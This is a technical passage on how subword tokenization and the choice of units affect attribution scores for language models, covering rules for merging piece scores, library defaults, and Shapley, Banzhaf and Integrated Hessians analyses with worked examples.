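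In one of their arguments, Dillitzer and colleagues compare two versions of a text in which the key phrase has alternating capitals. With the surrounding text in capitals, the total number of tokens rose by 10.8 per cent and attention to the phrase rose by 2.44 points. With the surrounding text in lower case, the increases were 4.4 per cent and 2.75 points. They conclude that attention does not simply follow the number of tokens. But the phrase has the same capitals in both versions, so it is probably split into much the same pieces. The extra tokens are in the surrounding text, where they would compete with the phrase for attention.

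A stronger control uses only sentences in which changing the case did not change the number of tokens. Alternating capitals still raised attention by 2.35 points, and full capitals by 0.54 points. The paper states that the tokens themselves were also unchanged, but this can hardly be literally true, since identical tokens would give the model identical input and attention could not change. If only the number of tokens was constant, the result is good evidence that case has an effect of its own.

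The difference between 0.54 and 2.06 points does not show how much of the original effect came from splitting. The smaller figure comes from short artificial sentences and the larger from standard benchmarks, so the difference could reflect the texts. Words that keep the same number of pieces when written in alternating capitals may also be unusual. Dillitzer and colleagues removed special tokens and rescaled the remaining attention, so a shift of 2.35 points may be a much smaller share of the weight that the heads originally assigned.

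Artificial splits provide the opposite control, because they change the pieces but not the text. A researcher could compute attribution scores for "advanced" as one token, as "ad" and "vanced", and as "advance" and "d". Any difference in the word's total score would come from tokenization. The last split would need care, since the model no longer processes it as the same word.

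## Merging piece scores into word scores

Readers usually want one score per word, so software has to merge the scores of a word's pieces. Sarti and colleagues call this kind of merging fundamental but "often overlooked". The choice of merging rule can reverse the ranking of words in an explanation, even when the model, text and attribution method stay the same.

### Six merging rules

Suppose a word has $n$ pieces with the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. These are the common rules:

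| Rule | Word score | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_j s_j$ | The total, and with it completeness | How the pieces share the total |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ | The average score per piece | The total |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ | The highest piece score | All other pieces |
| Largest absolute value | $s_m$, where $m = \operatorname{argmax}_j \lvert s_j \rvert$ | The strongest piece score and its sign | All other pieces |
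| First piece | $s_1$ | The score at the start of the word | All later pieces |
| Last piece | $s_n$ | The score at the end of the word | All earlier pieces |

Here is how they score three words from the same sentence:

| Rule | Word A: 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | Word B: 0.4 | Word C: +0.5, −0.4 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | A, B, C |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | B, A, C |
| Maximum | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | C, B, A |
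| Largest absolute value | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | C, B, A |
| First piece | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | C, B, A |
| Last piece | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | B, A, C |

Each of the three words ranks first under at least one rule. Word B scores 0.4 under every rule because it has only one piece.

Summing is best justified when the piece scores satisfy completeness. The six piece scores in the example add up to 1.1, and so do the three word scores under the sum. Under the mean, the word scores add up to 0.65, so the explanation no longer accounts for the whole change in the output. Zafar and colleagues rely on the completeness of SHAP and integrated gradients when they sum token scores into sentence scores. They note that summing also relies on the common assumption that tokens act independently. If tokens do not act independently, scoring the larger unit directly can give a different result.

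### Pieces with opposite signs

In word C, one piece counts for the output and another counts against it. Their scores sum to 0.1, which is the word's net contribution if the scores satisfy completeness. But a one-piece word with a score of 0.1 would get the same total, even though nothing cancels. Adding the absolute values gives 0.9, which reflects the size of the pieces' scores but not whether the word counts for or against the output overall.

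Taking the maximum leaves out negative evidence whenever a word has a positive piece. If all the pieces are negative, the word gets the score closest to zero. A word with piece scores of −0.1 and −0.6 gets −0.1, which leaves out most of the evidence against the output.

Taking the score with the largest absolute value avoids this error and gives −0.6, but a tiny change in one piece's score can reverse the sign. Scores of 0.50 and −0.49 give 0.50, while 0.50 and −0.51 give −0.51. The heat map would change from strong support to strong opposition, although the sum moved only from 0.01 to −0.01. Piece scores from methods that sample, such as SHAP, could differ by this much between two runs on the same text.

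### Words with many pieces

Ideally, a word's score would not depend on how the tokenizer happened to split it. Each rule achieves this only under certain conditions. Suppose one tokenizer keeps a word whole and it scores 0.6, while another splits the same word into three pieces:

| Scores of the three pieces | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pieces share the score: 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
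| One piece gets the whole score: 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Every piece gets the whole score: 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues averaged the pieces of Polish words and wrote that this makes a word's importance independent of tokenization. That is true only in the last case. If the method satisfies completeness and the two models give the same outputs on the text and the baseline, that case is unlikely, because the scores of other words would have to fall by a total of 1.2 to offset the increase.

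Summing piece scores favours words with many pieces if the scores include a positive amount unrelated to the prediction. Gradient norms and attention weights are never negative, so even irrelevant pieces usually get a positive score. If each irrelevant piece scores 0.05, an irrelevant word with six pieces gets 0.30 and outranks a relevant one-piece word with 0.25. The mean would give the irrelevant word 0.05.

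Random errors also affect the rules differently. Suppose the errors in six piece scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error of the sum then has a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 0.02 for the mean. The maximum tends to come from a piece whose error is positive, so if the six true scores are equal, it is on average about 0.06 too high. The maximum is therefore also biased towards long words, though less than the sum is when scores cannot be negative.

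Merging can also remove useful detail. *DePass* (2025) scores the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", where the tokenizer splits "Catalonia" into "Catal" and "onia". It finds that scores may spread across pieces, and suggests that a high score on one piece can mark the trigger for the model's memory of the whole word. The method's raw scores add up to the output logit, so summing the two pieces preserves the total but loses the separate scores that could show whether "Catal" was the trigger.

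### From embedding dimensions to one score per piece

Gradient methods need an earlier merge as well. They produce a score for every number in a piece's embedding, so "Explanation", which Sarti and colleagues split into "Expl" and "anation", would start with 1,536 scores in a model with 768 numbers per embedding. If $u_{jk}$ is the score of dimension $k$ in piece $j$, and there are $d$ dimensions, the usual choices for the piece score are

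$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{jk}, \qquad \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{jk}, \qquad \lVert u_j \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{jk}^2}$$

Averaging over dimensions is less of a problem than averaging over pieces, because every piece has the same number of dimensions. Dividing by $d$ therefore changes the scale of the scores but not their ranking. Taking the L2 norm is a bigger change, because it removes the signs.

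In Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, this choice made a large difference. Zaman and Belinkov fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They scored the words of English inputs and of their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. A program matched the words, so that the score for "8pm", for example, could be compared with the total for "20" and "Uhr" in German. Zaman and Belinkov argue that a faithful method should rank matching words similarly in both languages. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation:

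| Method | Mean over dimensions | L2 norm over dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Layer activation | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The absolute gradient hardly changes because its values are never negative and so can't cancel. The sum and the mean over dimensions rank pieces identically, so the poor result for the mean of gradient times input should largely apply to the usual dot product too.

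These figures are weaker evidence for the L2 norm than they seem. Layer activation uses the values inside one layer and not the model's output, yet its norm scored 0.70, almost as high as the best method. A method that cannot distinguish evidence for one answer from evidence for another can therefore do well on this test. Properties that survive translation, such as how common a word is, could produce much of the agreement. A high correlation therefore does not establish that a method's scores explain the prediction, although a low one is a reason to doubt the method.

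### The order of the two merges

If both merges are sums, their order makes no difference. With the L2 norm, it does. Software can add the pieces' vectors and take the norm of the result, or take each piece's norm and add those. The first result can never exceed the second:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j u_j \Big\rVert \le \sum_j \lVert u_j \rVert$$

The two are equal only if all the vectors that are not zero point in the same direction. Suppose a word has two pieces, with only two dimensions each, and their scores are (3, 4) and (−4, 3):

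| Rule for pieces | Rule for dimensions | Pieces merged first | Dimensions merged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | L2 norm | 7.07 | 10 |
| Largest absolute value | L2 norm | 5.66 | 5 |

Adding the piece vectors before taking the norm lets opposite effects cancel. If the two vectors were exact opposites, the norm of their sum would be zero, but the sum of their norms would be twice the length of either. Taking the norms first therefore gives a high score to a word whose pieces cancel completely.

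In the last row, merging the pieces first gives the vector (−4, 4), with one number from each piece. Its norm is 5.66, although neither piece has a norm above 5. For a word with $n$ pieces, merging first can give a norm up to $\sqrt{n}$ times the largest piece norm. This order can therefore favour split words, even though taking the largest absolute value seems to select a single piece.

### Defaults in Inseq and Interpreto

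The Inseq library (Sarti et al., 2023) has merging tools called aggregators, whose functions include the mean, maximum, minimum, sum, product, largest absolute value and vector norm. For gradient methods, the library normally takes the L2 norm over dimensions, rescales the results and leaves the pieces separate.

To get word scores, a user adds Inseq's subword aggregator, which by default keeps the piece score with the largest absolute value, including its sign. In the documentation's example, 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 become −0.7. Sarti and colleagues' own example merges pieces before dimensions. With the default settings, this is the calculation that gave 5.66 above. The first merge preserves the sign, but the L2 norm in the second removes it.

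To find where words begin, Inseq by default looks for the mark that SentencePiece puts at the start of a word, and it treats any token without that mark as a continuation. Tokenizers such as GPT-2's use a different mark. If Inseq finds no marks, it logs a warning and leaves the pieces unmerged. BERT needs the opposite setting because its tokenizer uses ## to mark continuations instead of word starts.

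This method can also attach tokens that are not word fragments. In one of Sarti and colleagues' examples, the full stop after "technician" becomes part of the word. The code would also attach a chat marker in the middle of a prompt to the word before it, because the marker does not begin with the word-start mark either. That word could then display the marker's score. Users should therefore remove or separate special tokens before merging pieces.

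The *integrated gradients* page for Interpreto, another attribution library, lists the mean, maximum, minimum, sum and a signed maximum, with the mean as the default. Its *attribution walkthrough* selects the signed maximum, which is presumably the same rule as Inseq's largest absolute value. If both libraries started with piece scores of +0.5 and −0.4, Interpreto's default would give the word 0.05 and Inseq's subword default would give it 0.5. Someone who moved from one library to the other could mistake this change in scores for a difference between models.

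### Attention to and from a split word

Attention weights need two rules, because a split word can both receive attention and give it. Clark and colleagues wanted to test whether BERT's heads link grammatically related words, but the tokenizer had split about 8 per cent of the words in their data. They added up the attention going to a word's pieces and averaged the attention coming from them. If $U$ is the set of pieces in the attending word and $W$ the set of pieces in the word that receives attention, the word-level weight is

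$$A_{UW} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U}\sum_{i \in W}\alpha_{ti}$$

Take a text with a whole word X and a word Y that has two pieces:

| Attending token | Attention to X | Attention to Y, piece 1 | Attention to Y, piece 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Y, piece 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Y, piece 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

X gives Y a weight of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, because Y's two pieces receive separate shares of the same attention. Averaging them would give 0.4, and X's weights would add up to only 0.6. For attention from Y, each piece has its own full set of weights. Averaging the two sets gives 0.5 to X and 0.5 to Y itself. Adding them would make Y's weights total 2, twice the total for X.

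The rule preserves the total attention but can change which word receives the most. Clark and colleagues took the most-attended word as the head's prediction. A word split into two pieces with weights of 0.25 each scores 0.5, so it ranks above a whole word with 0.4, even though the whole word has the highest weight of any single token. This is reasonable if the question is how much attention went to the word.

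Averaging over the attending pieces is harder to justify in generative models, where the last piece usually represents the whole word. If the pieces of a three-piece word attend to an earlier verb with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average of 0.37 hides the last piece's strong attention to the verb. Reporting the last piece's weights separately would show it.

To turn token scores into a sentence score, Walker and Ewetz take the mean of all the scores between a token in one sentence and a token in the other. Suppose an earlier sentence has 20 tokens that each influence a later sentence by 0.02, and another has five tokens that each influence it by 0.04. The shorter sentence ranks higher, with a mean of 0.04 against 0.02. Clark and colleagues' rule would add up the influence instead, which gives the longer sentence 0.4 and the shorter one 0.2, so the longer sentence ranks higher. Walker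 and Ewetz's scores measure influence per token, so they do not show which sentence had more influence in total.

### Merging rules in published studies

*Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) compares two classifiers that flag biased sentences in news articles. Ghosh summed the SHAP scores of each word's pieces to preserve their total, and corrected word boundaries that the software had misplaced. In one classifier, words had larger scores on average when it wrongly flagged a neutral sentence than when it correctly flagged a biased one. The other classifier had the opposite pattern.

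Ghosh also ranked words by their average absolute score. "Heartlessness" and "flippantly" were among the top words for the second classifier. A tokenizer may well split such rare words into pieces, and the word's score is then the sum of several piece scores. Summing is right for measuring a word's total contribution, but listing the number of pieces beside each word would help readers see how much the ranking depends on splitting.

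Chrabąszcz and colleagues used the mean to find the most important words in Polish texts, which they then misspelled or replaced to see whether language models changed their answers. They chose SHAP for the final test because changing the words it ranked highest fooled their smaller models most often. They could have chosen between the mean and the sum in the same way, by comparing the success rates for words ranked by each. This would show which rule is better at finding words worth changing, though not which is more faithful.

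Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) also use the mean of a word's piece scores in *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models*. Filipino words can have several prefixes, and "nakikipagtalik" ("fornicating") can receive five scores, one for each part. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in a word for a social group, such as "gay" and "straight". They hid each shared token in turn and measured how much better the model predicted it in the more stereotyped sentence. A negative score means that the token pushes the model towards the stereotype.

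These scores do not add up to a model output, so completeness is no reason to sum them. Gamboa and colleagues found that words for people, objects and relationships were most associated with bias in Filipino, whereas earlier work on English had pointed to actions. They rank categories by the proportion of words in each that contribute to bias. If that proportion depends only on whether each word's score is negative, using the sum instead of the mean would not change it, because the two always have the same sign.

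Using the piece score with the largest absolute value instead of the mean could change the result, however. Suppose the root of a five-part verb scores −0.10 and each of its four prefixes scores +0.03. The mean is +0.004, so the verb appears to reduce bias slightly, but the score with the largest absolute value is −0.10, which has the opposite sign. Filipino verbs can have many prefixes, so it would be worth checking whether the contrast with English holds under that rule.

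In a study of gender bias in translation from Turkish, Sarti and colleagues measured how strongly 49 job titles influenced the English pronoun. For titles with several tokens, such as "bilim insanı" ("scientist"), they kept only the first token's score. This prevents long titles from gaining an advantage from their length, but it ignores any influence from the rest of the title. "Bilim" alone means "science", and the omitted part makes the phrase refer to a person.

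### Agreement with human annotations

Studies that compare explanations with human judgements often score a word by the maximum of its pieces' scores. Annotators usually mark whole words, and it seems reasonable to count a word as important if any of its pieces has a high score. *Learning to Explain* copies each word's human label to all its pieces during training. This suits the maximum better than the sum, because a network that learned the labels perfectly would give every piece of an important word a score of 1, and the sum would then give an important three-piece word three times the score of an important one-piece word.

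Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, took the maximum. They then marked the $k$ highest-scoring words as the model's explanation, where $k$ was the number of words that the annotators had marked. To compare the two selections, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which the selections agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. For RoBERTa, the agreement between relevance scores and human annotations was 0.46 on the SST-2 film reviews and 0.41 on another set of texts labelled by sentiment.

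The merging rule can change kappa considerably. Suppose a sentence has ten words and the annotators marked two of them, word A from the first example and a word that every rule ranks first. Word B comes next, and the other seven words score close to zero. The sum selects exactly the two words that the annotators marked, so kappa is 1. The mean and the maximum select word B instead of word A. The selections then agree on eight words out of ten. The agreement expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is

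$$\frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38$$

If the annotators had marked word B instead of word A, the mean and the maximum would each have scored 1, and the sum would have scored 0.38. A rule may therefore get a higher kappa because it suits how people mark words, not because it is more faithful.

Taking the maximum also causes a problem in Eberle and colleagues' main experiment, which compared ordinary explanations ("why a nurse?") with contrastive ones ("why a nurse and not a physician?"). Contrastive explanations explain the difference between two class scores. With gradient times input, a piece's contrastive score is its score for "nurse" minus its score for "physician". Suppose a word's two pieces score 0.5 and 0.1 for "nurse", and 0.4 and −0.2 for "physician". Their contrastive scores are 0.1 and 0.3, so the maximum gives the word a contrastive score of 0.3, even though its maximum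 scores for the two classes, 0.5 and 0.4, differ by only 0.1.

Adding the pieces' contrastive scores gives 0.4, which equals the difference between the word's total scores for "nurse" (0.6) and "physician" (0.2). Taking the maximum doesn't guarantee this match. Here it gives the word a contrastive score of 0.3, although the word's maximum scores for the two jobs, 0.5 and 0.4, differ by only 0.1.

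Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, show that these comparisons are also sensitive to the instructions given to annotators. They also gave each word the maximum score among its pieces and selected the top $k$ words. On film reviews, integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient under some instructions and worse under others. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 for integrated gradients and from 0.39 to 0.42 for the plain gradient. Chiang and Lee did not repeat the comparison with a different merging rule.

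No published study seems to have varied the merging rule for word pieces while keeping everything else the same. The closest is *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024), which merges token scores into scores for whole examples in a prompt. The overall trend was the same with the maximum as with the sum, and the paper concludes that its results do not depend on this choice. That conclusion may not apply to words. The sum gives no example much of an advantage if the examples have similar lengths, but it can favour a word with six pieces over a neighbouring word with one.

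The missing experiment would take little compute, because researchers who have saved their piece scores can apply every rule to them without running the model again. They can then report how often the top words change and how much kappa changes. They should choose the main rule before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever one agrees best with the annotators.

### Choosing a rule

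Summing the piece scores is the best way to measure a word's total contribution, provided that the scores satisfy completeness. For gradient methods, this also means summing over the embedding dimensions, because taking an L2 norm over either the dimensions or the pieces breaks completeness.

The largest absolute value is usually better than the maximum for finding the strongest evidence in a long text, because it also finds evidence against the output. The two rules give the same result when scores cannot be negative. The mean suits scores that have no meaningful total, or questions about the typical strength of a word's pieces. It is a poor choice when a word is likely to have one informative piece and several uninformative ones.

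A word's last piece is useful for studying the middle layers of a generative model but a poor choice for input embeddings, where only an earlier piece may distinguish the word from another. For attention between words, Clark and colleagues' rule keeps the total attention from each word at one.

If two reasonable merging rules give different top words, showing the piece scores next to the word scores is safer. A reader can then see whether a word ranks highly because of one strong piece or several weak ones.

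## Choosing pieces or whole words as the units to remove

Merging rules start from scores for separate pieces. A perturbation method can instead remove all the pieces of a word together and compute one score for the whole word. This score can differ from the sum of the piece scores, even when both sets of scores satisfy completeness. The choice of units also determines which altered texts the model processes, and when the units are pieces, many of those texts contain broken words.

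### Shapley values with pieces and with words

The average over orders that defines a unit's Shapley value has this formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ units, which can be pieces or words, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the units in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the units in which exactly the units in $S$ come before unit $i$.

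Suppose a text contains "not" and another word with $k$ pieces. The output is 1 if "not" and all $k$ pieces are present, and 0 otherwise. With pieces as units, there are $k+1$ units, and adding one of them changes the output only if the other $k$ are already there. The sum therefore has a single term that is not zero, with $|S| = k$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{k!\,0!}{(k+1)!} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

With pieces as units, the word's $k$ pieces together get $k/(k+1)$, and "not" gets $1/(k+1)$. With words as units, each of the two units comes last in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. Words that never affect the output get zero in both cases, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows from the axioms behind the Shapley value.

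| Pieces in the word | Word's total, pieces as units | "not", pieces as units | Word and "not", words as units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 each |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 each |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 each |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.50 each |

Splitting the other word into three pieces is enough to move a quarter of the total credit from "not" to that word. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "unbelievably" into three pieces and "UNBELIEVABLY" into six. If the model treated the two spellings alike, writing the word in capitals would still raise its total credit from 0.75 to 0.86.

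The scores add up to 1 whether the units are pieces or whole words, so completeness is no reason to prefer either. The argument for words is that their scores depend only on the model's outputs for texts in which each word is entirely present or entirely absent. If two models with different tokenizers give the same outputs for all those texts, their word scores are identical, but the sums of their piece scores may differ.

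With occlusion, the gap is larger. Removing any one of the three pieces lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each piece scores 1 and the word's total is 3. Removing the whole word at once also lowers the output by 1, so the word scores 1, the same as "not".

*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) calls the sum of the members' scores a "trivial group explainer" and the score recomputed with groups as units a "quotient game explainer". It proves that the two agree for statistically independent groups if the model's output is a sum of one term per group. Language models rarely meet this condition, since the effect of "not" depends on what follows it.

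Summing token scores is still common. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores a sentence in the context by adding up the Shapley values of its tokens. The Shapley value's linearity justifies adding one input token's scores over several output tokens, but it does not imply that the sum of a sentence's token scores equals the score the sentence would get as a single unit.

### How much the units matter in practice

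Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, a working paper with later revisions, measured the effect of changing the units in real models. The prompts asked a model to choose between two flights with given prices and travel times. Mohammadi added up the absolute Shapley values of the two prices and two travel times and divided them by the total for the whole prompt. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share over 16 prompts depended heavily on the units:

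| Units | Number of units | Share for prices and travel times | Share if all units scored the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and line breaks | 49 | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| Each value with its surrounding words, and other phrases | 10 | 40.8% | 40% |
| The four values, and everything else as one unit | 5 | 64.7% | 80% |

The last column shows that the share of the prices and times fell relative to an equal share as the units got larger. It was more than twice an equal share with 49 units, almost exactly equal with ten, and less with five. Larger units also let opposite effects cancel, and when a price is grouped with "costs", the effect of both is attributed to the price. A reader who saw only the 64.7 per cent could conclude that the model's decision depends mainly on price and time, while the 19.1 per cent suggests the opposite.

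Mohammadi used words instead of tokens for two reasons. Researchers write and edit words, so each score applies to something they control. Every model also receives the same words, which makes scores comparable between models with different tokenizers.

### Where the difference comes from

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, trace such differences to interactions between inputs. They describe a model's output as a sum of AND and OR effects. An AND effect appears only if all its inputs are present, as when "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" together mean heavy rain. An OR effect appears if at least one of its inputs is present. In a film review, either "boring" or "disappointing" might be enough to signal a negative opinion.

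They prove that a Shapley value is a sum of equal shares of these effects:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{1}{|T|}\big[I_{\text{and}}(T) + I_{\text{or}}(T)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set of inputs $T$ that contains $i$, and each $I(T)$ is the size of the effect that belongs to that set. A tokenizer can therefore shift credit between words. An effect that involves five tokens is divided into five shares, and a word gets one share for each of its pieces in $T$. If the units are whole words, the same effect is divided into one share per word.

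In their example, the tokens are "rain", "-ing", "cats", "and" and "dogs", and the AND effect occurs only when all five are present. The two pieces of "raining" together get 2/5 of the effect. If the Shapley values were recomputed with the four words as units, "raining" would get 1/4.

Zheng and colleagues do not recompute the values in this way. They define a new score for a group $W$, such as the pieces of a word, which counts only the effects that involve the entire group:

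$$C(W) = \sum_{T \supseteq W} \frac{|W|}{|T|}\big[I_{\text{and}}(T) + I_{\text{or}}(T)\big]$$

For "raining", this coalition value is also 2/5. Their main result is that the sum of the piece scores equals the coalition value plus a conflict term:

$$\sum_{i \in W} \phi_i = C(W) + \sum_{\substack{T \cap W \ne \emptyset \\ T \cap W \ne W}} \frac{|T \cap W|}{|T|}\big[I_{\text{and}}(T) + I_{\text{or}}(T)\big]$$

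The conflict term collects the effects that involve some of the word's pieces but not all of them. If the model always uses the pieces together, the term is zero. But this does not mean that the summed score equals the Shapley value of the word as one unit. For a three-piece word and a single AND effect of size 1, the three scores are:

| What the effect requires | Sum of piece scores | Coalition value | Shapley value, word as one unit |
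|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and all three pieces | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "not" and the first two pieces | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "not" and the first piece | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| All three pieces, without "not" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the sum and the coalition value do not conflict, even though splitting the word moved a quarter of the credit. When the effect requires only "not" and the first piece, the conflict term is 0.50, even though changing the units makes no difference. Zheng and colleagues describe the problem as a disagreement between scores computed with different units, but their theorem explains the gap between the summed scores and their own coalition value.

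Their theory is more useful for checking whether a group is a natural unit. They measure the share of a group's interactions that involve the whole group, using the absolute value of each effect. In BERT-large, trained to classify film reviews, the score was 0.74 for "mesmerizing performances" and 0.43 for "rivaling blair", which cuts the title "Blair Witch" in half. The inputs were whole words, ten per sentence. Applying the same measure to the pieces of split words would show how often a model treats a word as one unit.

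### Banzhaf values

The Banzhaf value, another score from game theory, gives equal weight to every subset of the other units instead of averaging over orders:

$$B_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

It has a property called 2-efficiency. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), two merged players "should have the same value as they did before merging". Merging the two pieces of a word can still change the scores of other words, so 2-efficiency is not a complete solution for words with two pieces.

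Suppose the output is 1 only if "not" and both pieces of a word are present. Each of these three units affects the output with only one of the four subsets of the other two, so each scores 0.25 and the word's two pieces total 0.50. If the pieces are merged, the word and "not" each affect the output with one of two subsets, so each scores 0.50. Merging therefore doubles the score of "not", making it equal to the word's, but leaves the word's total unchanged.

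The guarantee also applies only to merging two units at a time. When a word has three pieces, each piece scores 0.125, for a total of 0.375, but the merged word scores 0.50. Merging two of the pieces preserves their combined score but raises the score of the third, so the total changes before the last merge.

According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), the Banzhaf value is the only score of its general type with 2-efficiency, and the Shapley value is the only one with completeness, so no score of this type has both. In the two-piece example, the Banzhaf scores add up to 0.75 before merging and 1 afterwards.

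### Scoring pairs

Both the word's 0.75 and its 0.50 leave out the fact that it does nothing without "not". Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians to show such dependencies. The method applies integrated gradients twice. The first pass computes a score for each input, and the second measures how much every other input contributed to that score. For two different inputs $i$ and $j$, the result is

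$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

All the pair scores, including each input's score with itself, add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The scores in each input's row add up to that input's integrated gradients score.

For a simple example, let the output be the product of four numbers, one for "not" and one for each of three pieces. All four are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input. Integrated gradients gives each number 0.25, so the word again gets 0.75. Treating the pieces as one unit wouldn't change this, because the straight path from the baseline moves all of them together. Integrated Hessians gives every one of the 16 ordered pairs a score of 1/16, which adds up to:

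| Source of the output | Score |
|---|---|
| Pieces of the word, alone and with one another | 0.56 |
| Pieces of the word with "not" | 0.38 |
| "not" with itself | 0.06 |

The middle row shows the dependence that the single word score does not show, but these scores need careful interpretation. Janizek and colleagues interpret an input's score with itself, after subtracting its interactions, as its main effect. But here "not" has a positive main effect even though it does nothing on its own. The pair scores also depend on the tokenizer. If the word were one token, its interaction with "not" would be 0.50 instead of 0.38.

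Janizek and colleagues tried the method on a DistilBERT model trained to classify film reviews. For "this movie was not bad", the model was 98.2 per cent confident that the review was positive, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network trained from scratch was 97.6 per cent confident that the same review was negative, and most of its interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In another review, "painfully" had a negative score of its own but a large positive interaction with "funny".

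For a split word, the pair scores could show whether its pieces work together or separately. But a text of 100 tokens has 10,000 ordered pairs, which is too many to show as a heat map over the text.

### Removing part of a word

Removing single pieces also makes the text even less like the model's training data than removing whole words does. Without ##lm, "ailments" becomes ai and ##ents, a string that rarely or never appears in that data.

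Removing one piece of a word can leave a different word. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, give the example of a tokenizer that splits "spending" into "_sp" and "ending", where the underscore marks a space. Removing "_sp" turns a sentence about spending into one about ending something. The score for "_sp" then partly measures the effect of introducing "ending".

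Replacing a piece with a mask token can cause the opposite problem. The model may guess the word from its other pieces, so the output hardly changes and each piece looks unimportant. Removing the whole word takes away those clues, although the model may still guess the word from the rest of the sentence.

Computing Shapley values often breaks words because it involves many combinations of units. Of the eight ways to keep or remove the pieces of a three-piece word, six break the word. In a text with five such words, only one combination in 1,024 breaks none of them.

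Whole words are sometimes also too small. Miglani and colleagues point out that removing "Palm" from "Palm Coast, FL" leaves a name that does not match a city in Florida. Removing many whole words also produces unfamiliar text. In Mohammadi's study, the baseline was a prompt with an underscore in place of every word, and a price surrounded by underscores carried little meaning for the model. Larger units only partly solve this problem.

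### Tools that let users choose the units

Captum's functions for generative models let users define the units. Miglani and colleagues use a template with five gaps: "{} lives in {}, {} and is a {}. {} personal interests include". The original values are "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His", and the replacements are "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her". The method always treats "Palm Coast" as one unit, and each altered text is still readable.

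They then used sampled Shapley values to explain why the model predicted golf as one of Dave's interests. "Palm Coast" scored highest at 1.08, followed by "lawyer" at 0.76 and "FL" at 0.61. These scores depend on the replacements. For this analysis, the software drew the replacement for "Dave" from common first names instead of always using "Sarah". With the template's fixed replacements, changing only the city puts Seattle in Florida, because the city and state are separate units. Captum can group them so that they change together, but the explanation then has one score for both.

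Users can also take the units from a parser, a program that analyses grammar. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) uses one to divide sentences into phrases, from single words up to the whole sentence. It matches the parser's words to BERT's pieces, then removes each phrase as one unit. In a mixed review, it identified phrases that counted for and against the prediction.

An early version replaced removed tokens with tokens from other texts, and [SEP] received high scores because inserting it changed the length of the sentence. Using [MASK] instead removed this artefact and made the method about 60 times faster. The final version took 183 seconds per text, while computing word scores and adding them up took 3,554 seconds. The switch to [MASK] could explain all of that difference, so the times are weak evidence that larger units save computation. Mosca and colleagues compared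 the quality of the explanations only by inspecting examples.

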